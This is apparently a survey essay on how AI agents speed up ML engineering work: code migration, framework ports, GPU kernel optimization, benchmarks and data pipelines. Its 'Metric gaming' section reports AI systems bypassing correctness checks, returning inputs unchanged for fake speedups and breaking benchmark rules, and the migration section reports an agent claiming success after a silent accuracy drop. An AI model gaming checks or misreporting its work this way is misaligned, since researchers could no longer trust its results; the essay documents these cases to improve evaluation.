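Dashboards have the same advantage as plots. Our researcher could ask for a web page that shows the loss curves of all 30 runs and, when she clicks on one, the arithmetic problems that model got wrong. Building this by hand might take two days, so she would probably have used a spreadsheet instead. An agent may build it in half an hour, and she can throw the page away if it later breaks. This is one of METR's "Cadillac tasks", so she has not saved two days, but the page may reveal a pattern in the errors that she would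 otherwise have missed.

Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and do long-postponed cleanup that would not have happened otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it without AI.

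### The costs of extra code

Code that works can still slow down later work. The best-documented problem is duplication. Bridgeford and colleagues cite an analysis of almost 200 million lines of code, which found that copied code increased and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) declined as AI use spread. This is a correlation, but copied code can cause trouble in research. If an agent writes a second copy of the function that scores answers and somebody later fixes a bug in only one copy, two models may get different scores because different code graded them.

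The amount of duplication depends on the model. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark hosted by the data company Snorkel AI, has 36 programming problems whose requirements change over 196 checkpoints. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved almost the same share under the strictest scoring, 14.8% and 14.3%. But Opus's score for cloned code was about seven times Astra's (0.085 versus 0.012). A researcher who checks only whether the code works would miss this difference.

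Agents may also write more code than a project needs. A request for one data loader can produce a general system that supports five file formats when the project will only use one, and someone still has to read the extra code. Bridgeford and colleagues warn of unrequested changes and of code that passes its tests but breaks the conventions of its field. They recommend specific requests, such as moving the data checks into a separate function, instead of open-ended requests to improve a codebase.

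These drawbacks matter little for a script used for only a week. They matter more for training and evaluation code that a group shares, because each later change has to work with the existing code. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though opinions differ. If they are right, a typical line is no harder to maintain than before, but there are many more lines to maintain.

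Somebody has to review the code that AI helps write. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

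## How much faster are code migration and refactoring?

Migration moves code to a new library, interface, framework or type of chip. Refactoring only reorganizes it, for example by merging two copies of a scoring function into one. Migrated or refactored code is easier to check than code for a new idea, because the old code shows what the new code should do. Either task can require thousands of small, similar edits. Google's move from x86 to Arm processors spanned almost 40,000 code commits, according to *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025).

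### The steps of a large migration

Google's advertising business used 32-bit integers to identify users, campaigns and other items. These run out at about 2.1 billion, so the company had to switch to 64-bit integers. In *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) describe how language models helped, and Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) give more detail in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*. The process has six steps:

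1. **Find the places to change.** An index of Google's code finds every reference to an ID, then references to those references, up to five steps away. This catches too much, so filters remove irrelevant lines.
2. **Generate edits.** The model receives a whole file, the suspect lines and an instruction in plain English. It makes three attempts per file.
3. **Compile and test.** Cheap checks run first, such as whether the model changed anything besides spacing. Compiling the code and running its tests come last.
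4. **Retry failures.** Google's migration toolkit can send an error message back to the model with a request for a repair. Developers edit the remaining files by hand.
5. **Review.** A developer inspects and corrects each change, then sends it to the team that owns the code. The ID migrations involved 306 reviewers in 149 teams.
6. **Roll out.** The two largest migrations needed a gradual release, and the system did not help with that.

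### Where Google's 50% comes from

Over twelve months, three developers used this system to migrate 39 kinds of ID. They submitted 595 code changes, and the model generated 443 of them (74%). Developers then edited 229 of those 443. The model accounted for 69% of all edited characters.

The developers estimated that the system halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations. They had no time records, and they had also helped improve the system with their feedback. Google also defined success as a time saving of at least 50%. Both papers report the estimate, but they cover the same project, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

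The number of finished migrations is a poor measure of the speedup because IDs vary so much in size. Two of the 39 account for half of all the edited characters, and the smallest required editing only 23 characters. An earlier manual migration of a single ID took about two years, so counting migrations would give a much larger speedup.

Human review can limit the speedup even when the edits are good. When Google moved old tests to JUnit 4, a Java testing library, it changed 5,359 files in three months, roughly 80 per working day. Google committed about 87% of the AI-generated code unchanged. The team limited the number of changes each week to avoid overwhelming reviewers, who were the bottleneck.

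The largest time saving that Nikolov and colleagues report is 89%, about a ninefold speedup, for replacing a date-and-time library. Technical leads estimated this by comparing several AI-assisted changes with their experience of doing such work by hand. The estimate covers only small groups of related files, and the migration was still unfinished.

There is less evidence on refactoring. The closest case is Google's use of a model to remove old experimental switches and the code that no longer runs once a switch is set permanently. The model did well at deleting unused functions but struggled with tests that covered several switches at once, which people also find difficult. Google gives no figure for time saved on this work.

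### From TensorFlow to JAX

Google is moving thousands of models from TensorFlow, its older library for building and training machine learning models, to JAX, which better suits its own TPU chips. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar et al., 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans the migration, another hands out the steps, and a third writes and tests the code.

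Migrating one production model by hand took an expert about 16 hours. Reviewing and fixing the system's version took about 2 hours, an 8x speedup. For a larger model, the time fell from 32 hours to 5, a 6.4x speedup. Experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7x for small open-source models, because these take little work to migrate by hand and someone still has to read the generated code.

The two production results may be optimistic. Google had already migrated both models by hand, and it used two hand-migrated models to write the system's instructions. If these are the same two, the system was tested on migrations that its instructions were based on. The system was less thorough on large models it had not seen, where an AI judge found only 59–65% of the required features in two models, compared with 82–95% in two small ones. The timings also stop once a model is ready to train, so they exclude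 any time spent on subtle errors that appear later.

In a company blog post, *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) say that such work used to take several months and now takes a few weeks. The migrations done by hand in the paper took two and four working days, so its timings can't support a claim about projects that take months.

### Why migrated code can run but train differently

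Google's pipeline relies on tests, but research code rarely has any. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, collected 148 research repositories and found that only seven had author-written tests. Even good tests may miss differences that matter in training.

For instance, frameworks have different default settings. Batch normalization, a common operation in neural networks, divides values by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The default ε is 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in Flax, the JAX library that Google used. The results differ by about 0.05% if the variance is 1, but by about 41% if it is 0.001. A migrated model could therefore pass a test on typical random inputs but compute badly wrong values for a feature that barely varies in the real data.

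Numerical precision can differ too. PyTorch, the most widely used research framework, normally calculates with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. JAX on a TPU often multiplies matrices in a 16-bit format that holds two or three. The same random seed also produces different starting weights in PyTorch and JAX.

Splitting work across chips can change the calculation. During training, each chip computes a gradient, which shows how to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. Many programs "clip" gradients, shrinking any that exceed a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and four chips compute gradients of 4, 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for a model with a single parameter. Their average is 1, which needs no clipping. If each chip instead clips its own gradient before averaging, with the same limit, the 4 becomes 1 and the average falls to 0.25.

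### Checking that two versions match

Suppose the researcher with the arithmetic experiment moves her model from PyTorch to JAX. She saves the starting weights and the order of the training batches to a file that both versions read. She also switches off anything random and sets both versions to 32-bit precision. Then she makes three comparisons:

| Comparison | Same in both versions | Tolerance |
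|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Weights and one batch | Largest difference below 0.0001 |
| Gradients | Weights and one batch | Within 0.1% for each group of parameters |
| Loss curve | Starting weights and 200 batches in order | Mean loss over the last 50 steps within 5% |

The first two tolerances are illustrative, and the third comes from Sun and colleagues.

Matching outputs are not enough to show that a migration is correct. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues give an example to show how the frameworks differ. The TensorFlow version keeps one layer's weights small by adding a penalty to the loss of 0.0001 times the sum of their squares. The JAX version halves this penalty and applies it to every parameter in the model. With the same weights, both versions give the same outputs but different losses.

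The gradients differ, however. For a weight of 0.5 whose gradient would be 0.001 without the penalty, the TensorFlow version adds 2 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0001, for a total of 0.0011. The JAX version adds half as much, for a total of 0.00105. The difference is about 4.5%, far outside the 0.1% tolerance.

Choosing tolerances is difficult. *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (Liang, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 0.0000001 on the largest difference in outputs for PyTorch-to-JAX ports. But neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2 are already slightly further apart than that, so a correct port could fail because of rounding alone. Loss curves need a looser tolerance because small differences grow during training. The researcher can judge how loose by running her old code with several seeds. If its loss varies by 1% between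 seeds, a 4% gap between the old and new code deserves investigation even if it is within the tolerance.

A single batch may also miss the inputs on which two versions differ most. Google's system searches for these inputs by repeatedly adjusting the input to increase the difference between the old and new layers, according to Rogers and Ranganathan. This could expose the batch normalization problem by finding inputs with very low variance.

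### How well agents preserve a model's behavior

Agents do much better when they can test their code against the original. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, an agent that used error messages to fix its code got 8 of 11 neural network modules to run, but only 3 gave the right numbers. When the agent also had worked examples and outputs recorded from the PyTorch version, 10 of the 11 gave the right numbers. On ten whole repositories, numerical equivalence ranged from 57% to 100%.

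*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen et al., 2026) tested agents on 63 PyTorch-to-JAX ports, comparing outputs, gradients and training behavior. The best standard agent scored 0.676, against 0.980 for known good solutions. It passed 93% of the structural checks but scored 0.67 on numerical agreement. Simply having it continue made 22 of the 63 ports worse. When it followed a procedure in which it repeatedly compared its port with the original, a second round made only 2 worse.

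Moving to different chips causes similar problems. Sun and colleagues had Claude Code move ten PyTorch projects from GPUs to TPUs. After the move, eight either still supported the original paper's main claim or matched a GPU run that had also failed to support it. The median migration took 1.9 hours, not counting time spent waiting for people, who intervened 2.4 times on average. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures raised no error. Many of these 26 only made the program very slow, but some changed the results.

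The clipping problem appeared when one project was moved to four TPU chips. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but accuracy had fallen from 86.5% to 84.9%. The agent blamed numerical precision, but that can't be the reason, because a single TPU chip with the same precision matched the GPU. A plausible cause is that clipping happened on each chip before averaging. Comparing the runs early would have revealed the problem, since accuracy at step 500 of 36,816 was 54% on the four chips and 73% on the GPU.

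Comparing runs can also produce false alarms. In the main study, the agent had to stop and ask for a decision if a short TPU run differed too much from the GPU run. This happened seven times, and only one of the stops revealed an error introduced by the migration. In one false alarm, the TPU's loss was 7% lower than the GPU's. In another, the two runs had learned from separately trained "teacher" models, and the gap fell from 5.3% to 0.3% when both used the same teacher.

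A ported program can also be correct but slow. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved a training program from Nvidia GPUs to Huawei's Ascend chips, where it at first took 4.4 times as long. Agents then tuned the program, which roughly halved that time.

None of these studies timed people doing the same work without AI, so none of them gives a speedup.

### Upgrades and mass fixes at Anthropic

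First-hand accounts of AI-led PyTorch upgrades are scarce. Anthropic describes a related but different task, in which Claude debugged a routine upgrade that had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company says this would normally take two to three days.

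The more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 resemble a migration because they involved many changes across unfamiliar code. They were meant to change how the software behaved, so they were not refactoring. The supervising engineer's estimate of four years comes to about 1,000 working days, or 1.25 days per fix. That seems plausible, since understanding and repairing other people's code is slow.

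Doing four years of work in a month is 48 times as fast by the calendar, but the speedup in human time depends on how long people spent directing Claude and reviewing its fixes, which Anthropic does not report. The speedup would be 50 if supervision and review took 20 working days in total, and 10 if they took 100 days spread over several people.

The estimate also assumes that a person would have made the same 800 fixes. Someone working by hand would probably have started with the bugs that caused the most errors, and might have stopped once the rest were rare. Repeating all of Claude's work might take a person four years, but they might have achieved most of the benefit much sooner. Timing engineers on a random sample of the fixes would test the estimate of 1.25 days per fix, but not whether a person would have made them all. The thousandfold drop in errors is stronger evidence that the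 work was useful, because it doesn't depend on guessing how long a person would have taken.

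## How well does AI write GPU kernels and speed up training code?

Agents have become good at speeding up programs that are correct but slow, as they did with the training program ported to Huawei's Ascend chips. In kernel work, "speedup" means a program's old running time divided by its new one. It measures machine time, so a large speedup doesn't mean that anyone saved much human time.

### What makes a kernel fast

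A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory close to its arithmetic units. Moving numbers between the two often takes longer than calculating with them, so many optimizations are designed to move less data.

One method is tiling. To multiply two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, a naive kernel fetches a whole row and a whole column for every entry of the result, for a total of 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, numbers. A tiled kernel loads blocks of 128 by 128 into fast memory and uses each number 128 times before discarding it, which cuts the total to about 1.1 billion. FlashAttention, a kernel for the operation that lets a language model relate words to one another, uses tiling to avoid storing a large intermediate matrix. *AutoKernel* (2026) puts the speedup from the original version at two to four times.

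Fusing operations into one kernel also helps. Suppose one kernel adds a constant to every number and a second replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. Together, the two kernels read each number from memory twice and write it twice. A fused kernel does both operations with one read and one write, which halves the memory traffic.

Smaller number formats reduce the amount of data a GPU has to move and speed up its arithmetic. A 16-bit number takes half the space of a 32-bit one. Recent NVIDIA chips also have Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *KernelBench-Verified* that the TF32 format lets these units handle 32-bit matrix multiplications at slightly reduced precision and up to eight times the speed. One line of PyTorch code turns TF32 on.

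These choices interact, and the best combination depends on the chip and the shape of the data. According to NVIDIA's *AVO* (2026), the two leading attention kernels for the company's Blackwell chips each took months to optimize by hand.

### The search loop

Agents optimize kernels by trial and error. An agent proposes a change, compiles the kernel and compares its output with that of a slow, trusted version. If the outputs agree, it times the kernel and decides whether to keep the change. In *AutoKernel*, each candidate must pass five stages of correctness tests, and a final check covers the whole model. Other systems explore several branches at once and return to promising earlier versions.

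In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a short prompt and a Blackwell B200 GPU, and asked it to beat a kernel that took 125 microseconds. Its first version took 302 microseconds. After about four hours and a rewrite in a lower-level language, its kernel took 154. The agent then judged that this approach was near its limit and switched to a newer type of Tensor Core instruction. This at first slowed the kernel to 235 microseconds, so a search that dropped every change that didn't help immediately would have abandoned it. The agent passed the target after 6.2 hours and reached about 96 microseconds after 8.9 hours, with no human intervention.

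### Scoring kernels with fast_p

The best-known test is KernelBench, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. It has 250 tasks on three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations, and whole neural networks. The model receives a PyTorch program and must write a faster one that gives the same outputs on five random inputs. The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks with a kernel that is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch:

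fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and speedup > p) / (number of tasks)

Five invented kernels, one per task, show how it works:

| Kernel | Correct? | Speedup over PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3.0 |
| B | Yes | 1.5 |
| C | Yes | 1.1 |
| D | Yes | 0.5 |
| E | No | 40 |

Four of the five are correct, so fast_0 is 80%. E is incorrect, so it doesn't count toward any score, however fast it is. Three of the correct ones are also faster than PyTorch, so fast_1 is 60%. Of those, only A is more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 20%.

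Other studies report an average, usually the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* speedups and takes the *n*th root. For the four correct kernels it is (3.0 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 1.25. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) instead uses the original program whenever the agent fails to beat it, so no speedup, and therefore no average, can be below 1. Under this rule D and E count as 1, and the average for all five kernels is 1.38.

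### From simple PyTorch to expert kernels

In early 2025, models did poorly on KernelBench. On an L40S GPU, the best first-try scores for fast_1 were 12%, 36% and 12% on the three levels. Giving models error messages and timings over several rounds raised these scores to 43%, 72% and 18%.

METR got better results from similar models by giving them up to 300 attempts per problem. On an H100 GPU, OpenAI's o3-mini achieved an average speedup of 1.81x, and using the best kernel from any model on each task raised the average to 2.01x. The search paid for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than about 27 hours, while a human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel. But the agents started from simple PyTorch code, and METR did not have people attempt the same tasks. The agents also could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a kernel written by experts, to new constraints.

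Companies were soon using such systems on their own models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the basis for new proposals. The agent made a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. DeepLearning.AI's *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* notes that the 23% gain was relative to rules designed by experts. The agent also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%.

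*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a Meta system that writes kernels for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and for MTIA, Meta's own chip. The system's kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions. Even a kernel of average speed is very useful if the chip would otherwise have none. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if a chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, that step may have to run on separate servers. In one case, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a response that should take less than 100.

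By 2026, AI agents were writing kernels that ran faster than those written by experts. In March, *AVO* reported a seven-day unattended search that produced an attention kernel up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. In October, Chen, Peng and colleagues found that kernels written mostly by Fable 5.1 were faster than human-maintained libraries for 8 of 10 operations. This comparison favours the AI somewhat, since each of its kernels handled a single data shape and a library has to handle many. Older models did much worse than Fable 5.1. On a set of 12 problems, average speed relative to strong existing kernels was 0.51 for Opus 4.8, 0.67 for Opus 5 and 1.18 for Fable 5.1.

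*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared kernels written by AI models with experts' kernels on 26 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's kernels averaged 115% of expert speed, while those of four other models reached only 50–59%. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 59% to 99% when it was given notes on the experts' designs but not their code, so it could evidently implement many designs that it had not thought of. One of these notes concerned an operation that updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix five times. The expert version does most of this work on a smaller matrix, 4,096 by 4,096.

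| Study | Hardware | Baseline | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, February 2025 | L40S | Uncompiled PyTorch | Faster on 18–72% of tasks, depending on level, with feedback | None |
| METR, February 2025 | H100 | Simple PyTorch | 1.81x (o3-mini); 2.01x (all models) | None on the same tasks |
| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | Google's TPUs; GPUs for attention | Google's existing code | 23% faster; up to 32.5% for attention | Beat expert-designed rules for matrix multiplication |
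| *KernelEvolve*, December 2025 | NVIDIA, AMD, MTIA | PyTorch | 1.25–17x | "Weeks to hours", by Meta's account |
| *AVO*, March 2026 | B200 | cuDNN; FlashAttention-4 | Up to 3.5%; up to 10.5% faster | Expert kernels |
| Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026 | B200 | Open-source libraries | 0.77–2.34x | Expert kernels |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | B200 | Expert kernels | 1.15x (GPT-6 Astra); 0.50–0.59x (others) | Expert kernels |

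The speedup depends heavily on the baseline. In D2K-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's kernels ran about 48 times as fast as the plain PyTorch programs, which were very slow, but only 1.15 times as fast as expert-optimized code. A researcher whose code no expert has optimized can hope for a speedup closer to 48 times, while a company with a kernel team should expect about 1.15 times.

Savings in human time are harder to establish. Google reports that AlphaEvolve cut weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, and Meta reports a fall from weeks to hours. Both compare a person's working time with a machine's running time, and leave out the time people spend setting up the search and checking its result. If an expert would need three weeks (15 working days) to optimize a kernel, and an agent's user needs one day for setup and checking, the speedup in human time is about 15, however long the search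 runs.

### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

A kernel usually accounts for only part of a training run. If it takes up a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a kernel takes 10% of a training run's time and an agent makes it twice as fast. The run now takes 90% + 5% = 95% as long as before, an overall speedup of about 1.05 times. Even an infinitely fast kernel would shorten the run by only 10%.

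AlphaEvolve's result follows this pattern. AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, still a lot of computing at Gemini's scale. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training time.

Much larger gains are possible when slow kernels take up a large share of the running time. Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026), which has the same name as the earlier paper, reports that one advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs handled over 60% more requests in the same time, and that another trained over 25% faster on MTIA. A 60% gain could come, for example, from making kernels that take up half of the running time four times as fast.

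### Optimizing the whole training program

Agents can also change the rest of the training code. In a test that Anthropic repeats on each new Claude model, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

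Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't represent real-world training speedups. The rise from 3 to 52 on identical code and the comparison with people are better evidence. But Anthropic doesn't report how long a person would need to reach 52, so the test can't show how much time AI saves people.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. An April 2026 note by METR counts 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent fused several operations into a kernel, another improved memory access, and a third discovered that a setting had not been taking effect in the compiled code for months.

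METR's researcher rated all four of the agents' ideas as shallow or moderate. People contributed several deeper ones, including Muon, a new rule for updating a model's parameters that developers later used in much larger models. Shallow and moderate ideas from people and agents together made training about 21 times faster, and the deep ideas added a further factor of only 1.5. METR cautions that recent human records look much like the agents', and that nobody disclosed how much the agents' failed attempts cost or how closely people directed the agents. The four agents predate the strongest current models.

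Similar methods work on the systems that surround models. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had AI search for better algorithms in ten case studies from computer systems research. One task was to spread the parts of a large model evenly across GPUs. The AI's algorithm balanced the load as well as an existing proprietary one but ran 13 times as fast. Each search took at most eight hours and cost $30 or less. Another task was to make data transfer between cloud providers cheaper, and there the AI found no improvement over the human design. The result is less clear for a third task, improving how well a team of AI agents wrote programs. The paper's summary lists a 7% gain, but all three search systems averaged below the human baseline in repeated runs with GPT-5.

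These searches automate two stages of research, designing solutions and evaluating them. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, more than 30 systems researchers reported spending about 40% of their time on those stages. By the formula above, eliminating that time would make a whole project at most 1.67 times as fast.

### Metric gaming

An agent that tries to reduce running time may lower the measured time without producing a useful kernel. Improving a score without doing the intended task is called metric gaming.

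The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs.) Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outside users soon found that some of them did not do the required calculation. One kernel with a listed speedup of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let kernels bypass the correctness check.

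METR found a similar flaw in its own study. When a program reserves memory without clearing it, the memory may still contain data left by another program. One suspiciously fast kernel probably got the reference program's correct answer this way, without computing it. METR removed the result after inspecting it by hand.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found GPT-5.5 using a different trick when it had to write a ReLU kernel for KernelBench. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and the test inputs were all positive. The model's kernel returned any input of the test's shape unchanged, which gave a measured speedup of 374x.

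A few such results can distort an average. If the wrong kernel E in the invented example passed the check, the geometric mean speedup of the kernels counted as correct would double from 1.25 to 2.5. The fast_1 score would rise only from 60% to 80%, because it ignores how far a speedup exceeds the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests to KernelBench that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and they turned on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline. With these changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup on an H200 GPU fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Most of the drop on sequences of operations came from the fairer baseline, so the old score had been too high even where the model hadn't cheated. The lower figure is consistent with the wins over experts in October, because here the models wrote each kernel in one step, without running or timing it, and had only five tries.

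Other tests use further safeguards:

- **Larger problems.** *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lengthened the ReLU task from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, which makes timings more informative.
- **Stronger baselines.** *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI kernels with those in leading software for serving models, instead of with PyTorch.
- **Audits.** A funding proposal on Manifund titled *KernelBench* describes a separate benchmark of that name. Its developer publishes each agent's full transcript and has disqualified several impressive results.
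- **Independent retests.** Chen, Peng and colleagues let agents write their own correctness checks, then tested the kernels again with standard ones. Fable 5.1 passed all 12 retests on the four main operations but only 22 of 26 on the others.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also list two runs in which Opus 4.8 broke the rules. It read the reference code in one and called existing library kernels in the other.

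### Why is serving code harder?

Agents can beat experts at writing kernels, yet OpenAI's agents completed only 25% of inference and serving tasks unaided. Besides running kernels, serving code groups requests from many users, manages memory and divides a model among chips. This extra work might explain the gap, but none of the kernel studies examined OpenAI's tasks, so any explanation is conjecture.

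The breadth of the work may be one reason. When Chen, Peng and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 to cover every listed data shape for an operation (up to 100) instead of one, the average speed of its kernels fell from 1.18 to 0.71 times that of existing kernels. Adding tools and a fixed workflow for kernel writing raised it to 0.97. The drop may be partly due to the time limit, since the agent had 24 hours whether it was covering one shape or all of them. But serving code also has to handle many shapes, among other things.

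How researchers count success could also matter. Kernel searches try many versions and keep the fastest that passes. If a serving task had an equally good automatic test, and each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 94% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a serving change may have no such test, for instance if the change fails only under heavy traffic.

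A company's serving code may also have few easy improvements left. In 2025, METR estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each new model design. Engineers may keep the easy serving tasks for themselves, or finish them too quickly to bother using an agent, which would leave agents with the hard ones.

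## What can AI take over in data pipelines?

Better data can shorten training, just as a faster kernel can. In NanoChat, a public contest similar to the NanoGPT speedrun, switching to a different web dataset cut the time to train a model of GPT-2's quality by 27% (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, *AutoData*, 2026).

Making such a dataset takes many steps. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents them for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data.

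| Step | What happens | In FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Download raw pages | 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites |
| Extract text | Strip out code, menus and adverts | A special library, which beat the archive's own text files |
| Remove duplicates | Drop copies and near-copies | Pages at least 75% similar, within each snapshot |
| Filter | Drop junk | Rules on language, repetition and punctuation |
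| Label | Attach a topic or quality grade | Educational value from 0 to 5 |
| Mix | Set each source's share | Web pages only |
| Check | Train small models on the result and compare them | More than 70 trial models |

A language model can process the data directly by grading, labelling or rewriting each page. A coding agent can write the programs that process the data, and can experiment with different ways of choosing it.

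### Grading a sample instead of everything

Using a large model to grade every document in a web dataset is expensive. Suppose a corpus has ten billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a large model costs $0.10 per million tokens. Grading every document would cost $1 million, but grading 500,000 of them would cost $50. A team can then train a small model, called a distilled classifier, to predict those grades and run it on the whole corpus.

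FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, made this method popular. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages for educational value. They used 410,000 of the grades to train a simple predictor on top of a small existing model, and tested it on the rest. The predictor then scored every page in FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens in total, and the team kept those that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens.

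The small model still has to process the whole corpus, which took 6,000 H100 hours. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, that costs $12,000, or $8,000 when scaled to the example's ten trillion tokens. The total cost of about $8,050 is less than 1% of $1 million.

Human time is a poor measure here. A person who spent one minute on each of ten billion pages would need about 83,000 working years, so the alternative to AI grading was a set of crude rules rather than human grading. The useful comparison is between models trained on the different datasets.

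### Do the trained models improve?

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text. Using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. More recently, *TBDFiltering* (2026) reported that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen with a language model's help did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample.

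The reason may not be that filters find text resembling the best sources. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that learn to tell a trusted "high-quality" set from ordinary web text. Such a classifier in effect ranks a page by a ratio:

score = (how common such pages are in the trusted set) / (how common they are on the web)

Suppose recipes make up 4% of both the trusted set and the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web. The filter scores text by the ratio of these shares, so recipes score 1 and physics problems score 10. Physics ranks higher even though recipes are four times as common in the trusted set. In the experiments, the filter helped mainly by removing noise. Stricter filtering usually raised benchmark scores, but beyond a point it often made models worse at predicting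 the trusted text.

A model trained with enough computing power may not need filtered data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered one. They estimate that the same could happen with a 240-trillion-token pool once training uses about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is roughly 700 times the computation needed to train a trillion-parameter model once on the whole pool, so filters should remain useful for some time. The estimate is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

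A filter also depends on good labels. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), randomly flipping some labels made filtering substantially worse. Setting the filter to catch nearly all unwanted text, even if it also discarded more good text, offset much of the damage when combined with a larger model.

### Rewritten and synthetic examples

Language models can also produce training examples. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), agents designed their own procedures for this. One procedure turned wrong answers to school maths problems into corrected solutions with full reasoning. Another repaired short programs until they passed their tests.

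Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, measured the effect of rewriting training examples for a model that answers questions about images. The model averaged 28.8 points on eight benchmarks before fine-tuning and 37.1 after fine-tuning on all 665,000 available examples. An agent then chose 10,000 examples and had another model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrite them. After 20 rounds of revision, the score was 34.7, or 71% of the gain from the full dataset, with 1.5% as many examples. Rewriting with fixed templates scored only 32.6. The rewriting model also mattered. With Gemma3-4B, the agent reached only 33.6, even after 25 rounds.

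### Agents that build pipelines

Data pipelines typically extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into usable tables. ELT-Bench tests agents on 100 such pipelines. The best agent originally got 11.3% of the required data models (the final tables) right, as cited in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026). On Spider2-V, where agents write code and operate professional data software, the best agent originally completed 14.0% of 494 tasks.

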